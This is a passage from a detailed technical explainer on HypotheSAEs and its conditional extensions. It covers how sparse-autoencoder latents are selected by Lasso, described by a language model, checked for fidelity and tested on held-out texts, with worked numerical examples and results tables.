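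HypotheSAEs uses a language model only after narrowing the latents to 20 candidates, so the cost of generating hypotheses depends on the number of latents selected, not the number of texts. Describing every latent first and having an annotator check every training text against every description would take far more calls. For the Congress dataset, it would take 114,000 texts × 4,096 latents, or about 467 million calls. According to the repository, 40,000 annotations of Yelp reviews cost $3.50 with GPT-5-mini. At that rate, the Congress annotations would cost about $41,000.

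Selecting latents by their activations before describing them saves work, but a latent that predicts the outcome well may have no good description. It then takes up one of the 20 places and contributes nothing.

### Headline pairs

For the Upworthy headlines, Lasso works on the differences between two headlines' activations, because the outcome belongs to a pair and not to a single text. Movva and colleagues shuffled each pair at random and called the two headlines A and B, and the regression predicts whether A won:

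P(A wins) = σ(Σₘ βₘ (zᴬₘ − zᴮₘ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In effect, each headline gets a score, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win.

In an invented example, headline A for an article about a cat has activations of 1.4 on a latent for surprise, 0 on one for questions to the reader and 0.9 on one for cats. Headline B for the same article has 0, 0.8 and 0.9. Subtracting B's activations from A's gives 1.4, −0.8 and 0. If the surprise latent has a positive coefficient and the question latent a negative one, both differences favour A. The cat latent has no effect because its activation is the same for both headlines.

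An article about a cat may get more clicks than one about a budget, however its headline is worded, and an article published on a busy day may get more than one published on a quiet day. Comparing headlines across articles would mix these differences with the effect of the wording. The two headlines in a pair share the same article and period, so comparing them avoids this problem. The subject can still matter when only one of the two headlines mentions it, which is how "mentions politicians, government actions, or political topics" could become a significant hypothesis, with a separation score of −0.10. A property that both headlines always share can never be selected.

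### When a latent predicts the outcome for the wrong reason

Most datasets are not paired, so a latent may predict the outcome only because both are linked to a third factor, such as a text's topic, when it was written or where it comes from. This is called confounding. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) takes an example from earlier work by Matt Taddy. National parks are not a partisan issue, but language about them predicts a speaker's party, mostly because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

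For example, suppose there are 1,000 speeches by members from western states, 70% of them by Republicans, and 1,000 by members from elsewhere, 40% of them by Republicans. In the west, 200 speeches mention parks, and 140 of those (70%) are by Republicans. Elsewhere, 20 mention parks, and 8 of those (40%) are by Republicans. So within each region, mentioning parks doesn't predict party. But over all 2,000 speeches, 67% of those that mention parks are by Republicans, compared with 53% of the rest, so the separation score is 0.14.

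Testing on held-out texts does not reveal this problem, because those texts contain the same imbalance between regions as the training texts. The hypothesis will pass the test, and it is correct as a claim about prediction. It misleads only a researcher who wants to know what the parties disagree about.

The published Congress results seem to include a similar case. The three hypotheses with the highest separation scores for Republicans concern asking for unanimous consent (0.30), Senate committee hearings (0.18) and the scheduling of Senate votes (0.17). Republicans had the Senate majority at the time, and the majority runs the schedule. If the majority changed, these hypotheses might well predict Democrats instead.

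### Selecting within groups

To deal with this, Xu and colleagues let the researcher name one or more covariates, which are recorded properties of a text other than the outcome. They changed the selection step to look for differences within strata, the groups that the covariates define. The other steps of the pipeline did not need to change because the autoencoder's latents are already fixed when selection begins.

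A stratum that interests the researcher may be rare, so that patterns in the rest of the data crowd out its own. A pattern may also reverse direction between strata. For example, criticism of the president comes mostly from Democrats in speeches from years with a Republican president, and mostly from Republicans in years with a Democratic president. With equal amounts of each, the overall difference between the parties is about zero, and plain Lasso will probably not select the latent for this criticism. Xu and colleagues propose a separate method for each of these two difficulties.

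Interaction-lasso targets reversals. It gives every latent an extra coefficient for each covariate. If Cₚ is the value of covariate p, the prediction for a text is

η = Σₘ zₘ βₘ + Σₚ Cₚ δₚ + Σₚ Σₘ Cₚ zₘ γₚₘ

As before, a Lasso penalty applies to all the coefficients. β is the general effect of a latent, δ is the effect of the covariate itself, and γ is the change in a latent's effect when the covariate is present. Suppose C is 1 for speeches before some date and 0 for later ones, and a latent has an effect of +1 before that date and −1 after. Then β is −1 and γ is +2. The method ranks each latent by the largest of its |β| and |γ| values, so this latent ranks high even though its average effect is zero. The δ coefficients serve only as controls.

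Interaction-lasso is weak because it has to choose among so many columns, 2,051 with 512 latents and three covariates. Most of the product columns are almost entirely zero, because a product is non-zero only if the latent is active and the covariate is present. A latent that is active on 3% of 1,440 texts is active on about 43 of them. If a covariate applies to a sixth of the texts and is unrelated to the latent, their product is non-zero on about 7. With so many products, each non-zero on so few texts, some will match the outcome by chance.

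Demeaned-reweighted-lasso targets rare strata. For each text in stratum g, it subtracts the stratum's average from both the activation and the outcome:

z̃ᵢₘ = zᵢₘ − mean of zₘ in g

ỹᵢ = yᵢ − mean of y in g

In the national parks example, a Republican speech in the west gets an outcome of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a Democratic one gets 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The 200 western speeches about parks then average (140 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.7) / 200 = 0, so parks no longer predict the outcome. Economists call this technique fixed effects. The headline design is an extreme case in which each pair is its own stratum. Subtracting a pair's mean leaves one headline with plus half the difference between their outcomes and the other with minus half.

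The method then runs a Lasso on the new values and weights each text by one over the size of its stratum. With a squared-error loss, it minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ (ỹᵢ − Σₘ z̃ᵢₘ βₘ)² + λ Σₘ |βₘ|, with wᵢ proportional to 1 / (size of the stratum of text i)

A stratum of 100 texts therefore counts as much as one of 900. There are no additional columns, and every text helps estimate every coefficient. But each latent still has one coefficient for all the strata. If its effect is +1 in one stratum and −1 in another, the effects cancel as they do in plain Lasso.

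Both methods depend on the researcher's choice of covariates. They cannot identify which covariates matter or correct for one that nobody recorded, and their results don't justify treating a hypothesis as a causal claim. Covariates that split the texts too finely leave too few texts in each stratum to compare. The researcher must first split numerical covariates, such as a speaker's age, into bands.

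### Tests on bills with known answers

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on summaries of congressional bills, which people had already sorted into topics and subtopics. They built two collections of summaries, A and B, with known differences. The outcome was the collection a summary came from, and the task was to find the differences.

The test of rare strata used three topics on government and the economy and three on social policy. Each topic supplied one subtopic to collection A and another to collection B. For example, A had bills on mental health and B had bills on the drug industry. Each method had to find the three social-policy differences and could return three hypotheses. Each collection had 1,200 bills, and at the strongest imbalance, social policy made up 20% of A and 80% of B. The covariates were three indicators, one for each social-policy topic.

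The test of reversals used ten subtopics and 3,000 bills. Before 2011, five of the subtopics were in A and the other five were in B. From 2011 on, the two sets switched. The covariate was the period, and each method could return five hypotheses.

An annotator marked which held-out bills fit each hypothesis, and Xu and colleagues matched the hypotheses to the true differences. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked bills that belong to the subtopic) and recall (the share of the subtopic's bills that the annotator marked). A perfect match scores 1. Each score is an average over ten random draws of topics.

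| Method | Social policy 50% of A | 35% of A | 20% of A | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lasso | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Separation score | 0.340 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.379 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.280 | 0.226 | 0.211 | **0.576** |
| Demeaned-lasso, no reweighting | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Demeaned-reweighted-lasso | **0.533** | **0.605** | **0.534** | 0.335 |
| Language model shown sample texts | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
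| The same, with covariate labels | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 | 0.325 |
| Random texts | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| Texts from the true groups | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.788 |

The bottom two rows are reference points. For "random texts", a language model described the difference between two arbitrary groups of ten bills. For "texts from the true groups", it received 20 bills from the two sides of a real difference, so this row is roughly the best any selection rule could achieve.

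Each new method did well only on the problem it was made for. Demeaned-reweighted-lasso scored 0.534 at the strongest imbalance, where plain Lasso scored 0.230 and the language model at most 0.090. Under reversal, interaction-lasso raised the score from 0.362 to 0.576 (p = 0.002), while neither demeaned method differed significantly from plain Lasso. Interaction-lasso did no better than plain Lasso under imbalance, even though it had the same covariates as the demeaned methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the large number of sparse columns. Another possible reason is that strong general patterns still took the three available places.

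Plain Lasso did surprisingly badly, no better than random texts at the two stronger imbalances and under reversal. It did about as well as the separation score throughout, so in these tests the choice between those two rules mattered much less than using the covariates.

Some of the gap reflects the information the methods were given rather than how well they worked. The three indicators directly identify the topics the test rewards. Plain Lasso was not given them, so it could fill its three places with differences in government and economic policy, which were just as real. Reweighting adds to the advantage because bills with none of the three indicators form a fourth stratum, and giving all four strata equal weight raises the social-policy bills from half of the total weight to three quarters. The method is meant to do this, but the scores therefore measure how well it finds the topics it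 was given more than how well it removes confounding.

The language model with covariate labels was given the same hint and still scored 0.080 at the strongest imbalance. Showing it 25, 50 or 100 texts from each collection made no consistent difference, and neither did switching from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5.4. The comparison was not quite even, though, because Xu and colleagues chose the autoencoder's size by how closely its hypotheses matched the true answers on validation texts, which is impossible on real data, and did not tune the language-model baseline for each condition. With equal shares of social policy, the language model with labels scored 0.410, slightly above plain Lasso.

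### Expert ratings on speeches and classroom transcripts

The correct hypotheses aren't known for real data, so Xu and colleagues asked experts which hypotheses were useful. They compared ten hypotheses from plain Lasso with ten from demeaned-reweighted-lasso, reasoning that reversals are rare in practice.

They used two datasets. The first was the Congress data, with the same split as Movva and colleagues. The covariate was whether a speech chunk contained substantive discussion of policy and not only procedure, as labelled by a language model. The second was about 10,000 transcript segments, each roughly seven and a half minutes long, from US mathematics lessons recorded between 2010 and 2013. The outcome was whether trained observers rated the teacher's handling of pupils' errors as low, or as middle to high. The covariate was the quality of behaviour management, which observers rated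 low in about 30% of segments.

Two researchers who knew US politics rated the Congress hypotheses, and two education researchers who had worked with the transcripts rated the others. They did not know which method had produced which list. They rated how much each hypothesis helped them understand the difference between the groups, from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). They then saw separate figures for each stratum and rated how much the breakdown added.

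Eight of each method's ten Congress hypotheses and seven of its ten classroom hypotheses had a counterpart on the other method's list, so the comparison depends on each method's remaining two hypotheses for Congress and three for the classrooms.

| Unique hypotheses | Ratings per method | Helpfulness, plain Lasso | Helpfulness, demeaned-reweighted | Value of breakdown, plain Lasso | Value of breakdown, demeaned-reweighted |
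|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 4 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Classrooms | 6 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 3.50 |
| Both | 10 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.40 | 2.70 |

The demeaned-reweighted hypotheses were rated 0.6 points more helpful on average, but with ten ratings on each side, that is a difference of only six points in total. Two raters with slightly different tastes could have erased it, and Xu and colleagues report no significance test. An average of 3.10 is also only "somewhat helpful".

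On the classroom data, two of plain Lasso's three unique hypotheses were about managing the class, such as having pupils hand out papers or put away materials. Demeaned-reweighted-lasso's three included checking in with individual pupils, which was 20.6 percentage points more common in the better-rated segments, and asking pupils to explain ideas to one another in small groups, which was 6.6 points more common. The covariate was meant to produce this shift from managing pupils to teaching them. The third hypothesis, long discussions of units of weight, was almost equally common in better- and worse-rated segments and looks like a quirk of the lessons recorded.

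On the Congress data, demeaned-reweighted-lasso added border security and claims that the economy was strong. But both lists still contained three hypotheses about procedure: requests for unanimous consent, committee meetings and the scheduling of votes. Subtracting stratum averages removes the difference between procedural and policy speeches, but not any difference between the parties within the procedural speeches. If Republicans made most of the requests for unanimous consent, those requests still predict party among procedural speeches. A researcher interested only in policy could drop the procedural speeches before selecting latents.

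## Describing each latent in words

After selection, the analyst has 20 latents that predict the outcome but does not yet know what each one represents. A language model proposes a phrase for each latent by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly. Researchers had already used this method to describe the internal units of language models. Movva and colleagues tried several versions of it and measured how much the quality of the phrase matters for predicting the outcome.

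### Which texts the language model receives

The analyst first sorts the texts that activate the latent by how strongly they activate it. In the standard setting, the strongly activating texts are ten random ones from the top tenth of this list, and the weakly activating texts are ten random ones from the bottom tenth. An average latent in the Yelp autoencoder is active on about 6,250 of the 200,000 training reviews, so the language model receives 10 of the 625 reviews with the highest activations and 10 of the 625 with the lowest. The pipeline cuts each text off after 256 words.

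Earlier work compared the texts that activate a latent most strongly with random texts, most of which do not activate it. The resulting descriptions can be too broad. Suppose a latent is active on complaints about rude staff. Many random reviews do not mention staff at all, so "mentions the staff" would separate the two groups almost as well as "complains about rude staff". Reviews that activate the latent weakly are more likely to mention the staff, perhaps saying that a waiter seemed impatient, so separating them from the strongly activating reviews takes a more exact phrase. Movva and colleagues call these weakly activating texts hard negatives and say that they make the descriptions more precise.

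Hard negatives can also push a description towards an extreme. If the weakly activating texts contain a mild form of the concept, the description may have to specify the strongest form to exclude them. This may be why one Yelp hypothesis is about "extreme enthusiasm" and extensive use of exclamation points, even though another already covers their enthusiastic use.

### What the prompt contains

Movva and colleagues prompt the model to act as a machine learning researcher who wants to know which text features activate a unit in a neural network. The prompt contains the two groups of texts, three example features (one is about a patient having seizures) and three rules. The feature should be concrete, present in the first group and absent from the second, and as specific as possible while still applying to every text in the first group. For example, if all the strongly activating texts mention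 golden or Labrador retrievers, the answer should be "mentions retriever dogs", because "mentions dogs" would be too broad and "mentions Golden retrievers" too narrow. The model has to return a single phrase.

The prompt describes the second group as texts that do not activate the unit, although in the published experiments they activate it weakly. Movva and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate wording would change the answers.

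The prompt does not mention the outcome. The language model receives reviews without star ratings and speeches without party labels, so it cannot favor phrases that sound predictive of the outcome. The code repository lets analysts add instructions about their dataset, for example that all the texts are restaurant reviews and that features should describe a specific aspect of a review. If those instructions mention the outcome, the model can favor such phrases.

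### Scoring three candidates

GPT-4o wrote three candidate descriptions for each latent, one per run of the prompt, with a new random sample of texts each time. It ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its answers vary somewhat between runs.

To choose between the candidates, the pipeline takes 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts, and the annotator marks which of them fit each candidate. Precision is the share of marked texts that are strongly activating, and recall is the share of strongly activating texts that are marked. As in the tests on bills, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

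Here is an invented example with three candidates for the latent about rude staff.

| Candidate | Strong texts marked | Weak texts marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions bad service" | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| "complains about rude staff" | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| "says that a manager shouted" | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

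The first candidate is too broad and the third is too narrow, so the pipeline keeps the second.

An uninformative description can still have a fairly high F1. One that fits every text would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. In the final version of their work, Movva and colleagues report a mean F1 of 0.84 for the descriptions of their latents. They also trained a small network to predict the outcome directly and described its 20 internal units in the same way. Those descriptions had a mean F1 of 0.64, slightly below 0.67.

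### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

The range from which the analyst draws the strongly activating texts affects how specific the description is. Movva and colleagues found that the top tenth worked well for large datasets but gave descriptions that were too narrow for smaller ones. On the Wikipedia articles, a latent active on articles about European leaders in general could be described as "articles about Napoleon". So they widened the range for some datasets.

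| Dataset | Strongly activating texts come from |
|---|---|
| Yelp, Congress | top 10% of activations |
| Headlines, Wikipedia | top 20% |
| Bills | top 50% |

Movva and colleagues chose these ranges by hand, and they say what counts as too specific depends on what the analyst needs. A political scientist may want to know that Democrats criticise the administration, or that they criticise its handling of the Iraq war, and no score can determine which description is more useful. Widening the range usually produces broader descriptions.

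The choice is a bigger problem on the test collections with known answers. For Wikipedia, the team picked a range that made the descriptions about as detailed as the dataset's own topic labels, then measured how well the descriptions matched those labels, which gave the method some information about the answers. The three real datasets have no reference topics, so this problem does not arise there.

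The current code's default settings differ from the published procedure. The code uses the ten texts with the highest activations and ten random texts on which the latent is inactive, and it has GPT-5.2 write only one candidate description. In the repository, Movva and colleagues warn that the default can produce overly specific descriptions, and they suggest sampling from the top tenth or fifth if this happens.

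### The triangle inequality

The pipeline selects latents by how well their activations predict the outcome, but its output is a list of descriptions. Movva and colleagues prove that a description that closely matches its latent must have a separation score similar to the latent's, a result they call a triangle inequality.

Say that a text "fits" if the description applies to it, and that it is "active" if the latent's activation on it exceeds some threshold. Recall is now the share of active texts that fit, and precision is the share of fitting texts that are active. Both are shares of the whole collection rather than of 200 chosen texts. The mismatch between description and latent is

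δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(does not fit), P(inactive))

A smaller δ means higher fidelity. Most latents and descriptions apply to few texts, so the denominator is usually close to 1, and δ is roughly one minus the lower of recall and precision. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the theorem is

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ δ

The proof compares the two groups of texts used in each score. Let a be 1 − precision, the share of texts fitting the description on which the latent is inactive. Let b be 1 − recall, the share of texts activating the latent that do not fit the description. Let g be the larger of a and b.

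1. Compare the fitting texts with the active texts. Many texts belong to both groups, and their mean outcome is m. The fitting texts that are inactive have mean outcome u, and the active texts that do not fit have mean outcome v. Then

   mean of fitting texts = (1 − a)m + au

   mean of active texts = (1 − b)m + bv

The first minus the second is (b − a)m + au − bv. Since m, u and v all lie between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when u = 1 and v = 0, which gives (b − a)m + a. That equals a when m = 0 and b when m = 1, so the difference never exceeds g. By the same reasoning with u = 0 and v = 1, it is never lower than −g.

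2. Compare the texts that do not fit with the inactive texts. The same argument applies, and the texts that belong to only one of the two groups are the same ones as before, but they are now a share of different and usually much larger groups. The share of inactive texts that fit is a × P(fits) / P(inactive). The share of non-fitting texts that are active is b × P(active) / P(does not fit). Let q be the smaller of P(inactive) and P(does not fit). Both denominators are at least q, and P(fits) and P(active) are at most 1 − q. So each share is at most g(1 − q)/q, and the two means differ by no more than that.

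3. A separation score is the first kind of mean minus the second, so the two scores differ by at most g + g(1 − q)/q = g/q, which is δ. Taking the absolute value of each score can only bring them closer together.

For example, suppose a latent is active on 900 of 9,000 headlines. A description with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9 fits 720 of those 900 headlines and 80 of the others.

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
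|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Does not fit | 180 | 8,020 | 8,200 |
| Total | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

The lower of recall and precision is 0.8, and 90% of headlines are inactive, so δ = 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. If the latent has a separation score of 0.40, the description's score must be at least 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18.

A gap this large is possible. Suppose the 180 headlines that the description misses all won, and all the other headlines lost. The latent's score is then 180/900 = 0.20, while the description's is 0 − 180/8,200 = −0.02, so the two differ by 0.22. But the missed headlines would have to contain all of the latent's predictive power. If they are no different from the other active headlines, and the 80 fitting but inactive ones are no different from other inactive headlines, the loss is proportional to the latent's score:

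S(description) = S(latent) × (precision − share of non-fitting texts that are active)

With the numbers above, the factor is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so if a latent has a score of 0.16, its description would have a score of about 0.14.

Recall affects this formula very little when the latent is rare. A description that is too narrow can therefore keep nearly all of the latent's separation score and still predict poorly, with a lower AUC or R², because it fits too few texts to account for much of the outcome.

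### How much the bound guarantees

The bound is often too loose to guarantee anything at the fidelities that Movva and colleagues report. F1 lies between precision and recall, so the lower of the two is at most F1. If F1 is 0.79, the median for the best of ten descriptions on Yelp, δ is at least 0.21. At the mean of 0.84, δ is at least 0.16.

The 15 significant headline hypotheses have separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26 in absolute value, and all but one are 0.16 or smaller. If their latents have scores of about the same size, then with a δ of 0.16 or more, the theorem's lower bound is zero or less for 14 of the 15. In that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that those 14 descriptions predict clicks, and only the final test shows that they do.

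The guarantee is more useful for the other two datasets. Seven of the 15 significant Congress hypotheses have scores above 0.21 in absolute value, and the largest are 0.45. Star ratings span four stars, so a δ of 0.21 corresponds to 0.84 stars. If a rare latent lowers ratings by 2.3 stars, its description would lower them by at least about 1.5. For a latent that is active on 30% of reviews, the same recall and precision give a δ of 0.30, or 1.2 stars, so the guarantee is weaker for common complaints.

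These figures also rest on the incorrect assumption that the reported F1 reflects recall and precision over all the texts. The annotator marks only texts from the two ends of the activation range. In the published procedure, it never marks texts on which the latent is inactive, though these make up about 97% of the Yelp reviews for an average latent.

Suppose a latent is active on 6,000 of 200,000 reviews. Its description fits 90 of the 100 strongly activating texts in the scoring sample and 10 of the 100 weakly activating ones, so its F1 is 0.90. Suppose the description also fits half of all the active reviews (3,000) and 5% of the inactive ones (9,700). Its precision over the whole collection is then only 0.24, and δ is 0.82. At that δ, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, even though the F1 is high.

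This description may still be good, because the latent may not activate on many reviews that contain its concept. Sampling the ends can also make F1 too low, because a weakly activating text may contain a mild form of the concept, which counts as an error if the annotator marks it.

Researchers who describe the units of other neural networks have noticed a similar problem. *Beyond Top Activations* argues that crowdsourced evaluations are unreliable because they typically show human raters only the inputs with the highest activations, and it proposes using a model to pick the most informative inputs. To score a description, the research group EleutherAI draws 70 texts, seven from each tenth of the activation range, and has a language model judge whether the right tokens in each text are marked as active. HypotheSAEs has one activation per text, so this token test does not apply, but an analyst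 could easily draw texts from every tenth and add some inactive ones.

The theorem gives a good reason to pick predictive latents before describing them, and it identifies which quantity to improve. Only an experiment can show whether a higher F1 gives better hypotheses.

### Better descriptions predict better

Movva and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews. They generated ten candidate descriptions, three times as many as usual, for each of the 20 latents that Lasso had selected. They scored the candidates by F1 and kept two sets, one with the best description of each latent and one with the worst. GPT-4o-mini then marked which descriptions in each set applied to each of the 10,000 held-out reviews.

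| | Best description of each latent | Worst description of each latent |
|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| R² of all 20 descriptions together | 0.76 | 0.61 |

For 17 of the 20 latents, the description with the higher F1 also had the higher R² on its own (p = 0.002). One latent's best description, about disputes over billing or refunds, had an F1 of 0.79 and an R² of 0.10. Its worst, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, had an R² of 0.003, which is not significant. Both descriptions plausibly fit reviews about refunds, but the second also fits some reviews that end happily.

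The experiment shows that F1 is useful for choosing between descriptions, even though the annotator marks only the extremes. But it overstates the gain in practice, because it compares against the worst of ten descriptions, while an analyst would normally choose the best of three over an average one. GPT-4o-mini also did the marking for both F1 and R², so a vague phrase that it cannot apply consistently will score low on both, whether or not the phrase names the right concept. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing phrases that are easy for this annotator to apply.

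A comparison on the Congress data is closer to the choice an analyst faces. When Movva and colleagues ran the pipeline with one description per latent and no scoring, they got 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15, with the same AUC of 0.70, and the cost fell from $1.29 to $0.15. They tried this only on Congress, and the simplification may matter more on Yelp, where the description step loses more.

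Movva and colleagues also measured fidelity with the R² between the annotator's marks and the activations on 100 top texts and 100 random ones. The hypotheses selected this way were not significantly better or worse at predicting the outcome than those selected by F1. Most random texts are inactive, so this is some evidence that leaving inactive texts out of the F1 sample does little harm on Yelp.

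### Testing the prompt

Movva and colleagues chose the rest of the procedure by varying one element at a time and comparing the F1 scores for the top 100 latents on Yelp. The baseline was the published procedure, with three candidates and ten texts of each kind.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on mean F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
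| One sorted list of texts with their activations, instead of two groups | −0.06 |
| 10 texts in the prompt instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 texts in the prompt instead of 20 | none |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | −0.03, not significant |
| Temperature of 0 or 1 instead of 0.7 | −0.01, not significant |
| Top-activating and random texts instead of high and weak | not significant |

Prompt format had the largest effect. GPT-4o described the latents better when given two groups of texts than when given a sorted list with numbers, even though the list contains more information. Perhaps it is harder to find a pattern in 20 graded examples than to see what ten texts have in common.

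Some of the gain from extra candidates is probably noise. F1 on 200 texts is noisy, so the highest of three scores will tend to be higher than a single score even when the three descriptions are equally good. An analyst could get a better estimate of the chosen description's quality by scoring it again on new texts.

When asked to use chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-4o sometimes finished without giving a description. O'Neill and colleagues had used this method to describe their latents, and Movva and colleagues still think it is promising because models built for reasoning may do better. The repository now defaults to a newer model, so both chain-of-thought reasoning and the sorted list are worth testing again.

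Sampling the top-activating texts along with random ones gave more specific descriptions than sampling texts with high and weak activations. These descriptions had higher precision but lower recall, so F1 was roughly the same for both methods. Movva and colleagues chose high and weak activations because the other method sometimes gave hypotheses that were too specific to predict well.

### Where predictive power is lost

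The pipeline can lose information about the outcome at several steps, including the description step. To locate the losses, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression at each of four stages and compared how well the regressions predicted the outcome. The regressions used, in order, the 1,536 numbers of the embedding, the activations of all the latents, the activations of the 20 selected latents, and the annotator's yes-or-no marks for the 20 descriptions.

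| Dataset | Where the main loss occurs | Size of the loss | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | from the embedding to all latents | 0.08 in AUC | a larger autoencoder or more texts |
| Yelp | from the 20 latents to their descriptions | 0.06 in R² | better descriptions or annotation |
| Congress | from all latents to 20 | the only loss | more hypotheses |

A better prompt would not help much with the headlines, because the autoencoder has already discarded much of what predicts clicks. A larger autoencoder did not raise the AUC, so the remaining option is to collect more headlines. That isn't possible for Upworthy, because the pipeline already uses every usable test in the archive.

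Movva and colleagues give three possible causes for the loss on Yelp. The descriptions may be imperfect, GPT-4o-mini may apply them wrongly, or a yes-or-no label may be too crude to replace an activation that can take many values. The last is plausible for reviews, because a yes-or-no label for "uses exclamation marks enthusiastically" loses the difference between one exclamation mark and ten, which an activation can capture.

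An analyst can test this explanation without a language model by replacing each activation with 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not, then fitting the regression again. If R² falls by about 0.06, the yes-or-no format caused the loss, and better descriptions will not recover it. If R² hardly changes, the analyst can have a stronger model mark a few hundred reviews and compare its marks with those of GPT-4o-mini to check whether annotation errors caused the loss.

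On the Congress data, the 20 descriptions predicted the speaker's party as well as the 20 latents did. Movva and colleagues take this as a sign of very high fidelity. However, a description can match its latent poorly and still predict party equally well. For example, one hypothesis is that a speech that "criticizes Republican leadership or policies" comes from a Democrat, which would hold however closely the phrase matched the latent. To check whether a description matches its latent, an analyst also needs to look at its F1, preferably on a sample that includes texts where the latent is inactive.

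## Testing the hypotheses on held-out texts

The final test uses only the 20 descriptions, not the latents. The annotator marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a regression then shows whether the marks predict the outcome.

### Marking the texts

The annotator, GPT-4o-mini in the published experiments, receives one text and one description at a time. Movva and colleagues instructed it to answer yes or no, to cite its evidence in at most a sentence, and to answer no when uncertain. Their prompt also contains seven worked examples. In one, the description is that the breakfast is good, and the text is a passenger's praise for an airline's staff. The answer is no because the text does not mention breakfast. In another, the description is that the text appreciates the writing style. The answer is yes because the text praises a paper's clear presentation, although it attacks the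 paper's logic. Examples like these should discourage the annotator from basing its answers on a text's overall tone.

The result is a table of zeros and ones with one row per held-out text and one column per description. The 12,000 held-out speech chunks need 240,000 marks. At the code repository's price for GPT-5-mini, these would cost about $21, compared with $1.29 for generating the hypotheses. Marking only a sample of the held-out texts costs less but makes weak effects harder to detect.

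### The regression and its threshold

The analyst regresses the outcome on all 20 columns at once. For star ratings, the model is

yᵢ = α + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + β₂₀xᵢ₂₀ + error

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if text i fits description j and 0 if it does not. For the speeches and headlines, a logistic regression replaces the linear one. Each coefficient β comes with a p-value, the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the true one were zero.

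The usual significance threshold of 0.05 is too lenient for 20 hypotheses. If all 20 were useless and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Movva and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance that any of 20 useless hypotheses passes is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, even if the tests are not independent. By this standard, 15 of the 20 hypotheses were significant on each of the three real datasets.

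The repository's default is more lenient. It divides 0.1 by the number of hypotheses, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for 20 hypotheses. An analyst who wants to compare a count of significant hypotheses with the published counts has to change this setting.

### Why the test needs new texts

If an analyst tested all 4,096 Congress latents on the training texts at the 0.0025 threshold, about ten would pass by chance (4,096 × 0.0025) even if none had any link with party. Lasso selects the strongest predictors from the same 4,096 latents, so it tends to include some that predict party in the training texts only by chance.

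Luck in the training texts does not carry over to the held-out texts, so a useless description that reached the final 20 that way still has only a 1 in 400 chance of passing the test. The Bonferroni correction therefore needs to count only the 20 descriptions, not the thousands of latents that the pipeline searched. An analyst who tests every latent directly, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* proposes, has to correct for all of them.

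Testing on new texts also gives more accurate effect sizes, because a latent selected for its strong link with the outcome in one set of texts will usually have a weaker link in another. The overall AUC and R² are still very slightly too high, because the final regression is fitted and evaluated on the same held-out texts. With 10,000 reviews, though, 20 columns unrelated to the outcome would produce an R² of only about 0.002.

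This protection works only once. If an analyst sees a disappointing result, changes the seed or the prompt, and tests again on the same held-out texts, those texts have started to influence which hypotheses the analyst selects. Keeping a second held-out set for the last run avoids this.

### Three measures that can disagree

One of the 15 significant Congress hypotheses is "discusses economic growth or growth rates". Its separation score is 0.01, so speeches that discuss growth are almost as likely to come from Democrats as speeches that don't. Its AUC is 0.50, so knowing only whether a speech discusses growth predicts the speaker's party no better than guessing.

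The hypothesis can still be significant because its coefficient compares speeches with the same marks on the other 19 descriptions. The invented example below has 10,000 speeches and only one other description, "criticises government policies".

| | Discusses growth | Does not discuss growth |
|---|---|---|
| Does not criticise policies | 400 speeches, 75% Republican | 7,200 speeches, 60% Republican |
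| Criticises policies | 600 speeches, 40% Republican | 1,800 speeches, 25% Republican |
| All speeches | 1,000 speeches, 54% Republican | 9,000 speeches, 53% Republican |

Within each of the first two rows, speeches about growth are 15 percentage points more likely to be Republican. But they are also much more often critical of the government, and critical speeches are more often by Democrats, so the two differences nearly cancel and the separation score is 0.01. A linear regression on both columns gives growth a coefficient of 0.15. Without the column for criticism, the coefficient would also be 0.01.

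Something similar probably happened in the real data, but the published tables give separation scores and AUCs without the coefficients. Readers therefore cannot tell which party a speech about growth predicts when the other marks are held fixed. The repository's output includes both numbers, with a p-value for each.

Overlap between descriptions can also hide a real predictor. If two descriptions fit nearly the same reviews, the regression cannot isolate the effect of either, and both may miss the threshold although either would pass alone. So some of the five hypotheses that failed on each dataset may be redundant or too rare to test, rather than false. The p-value of the separation score can help an analyst distinguish these from hypotheses with no link to the outcome.

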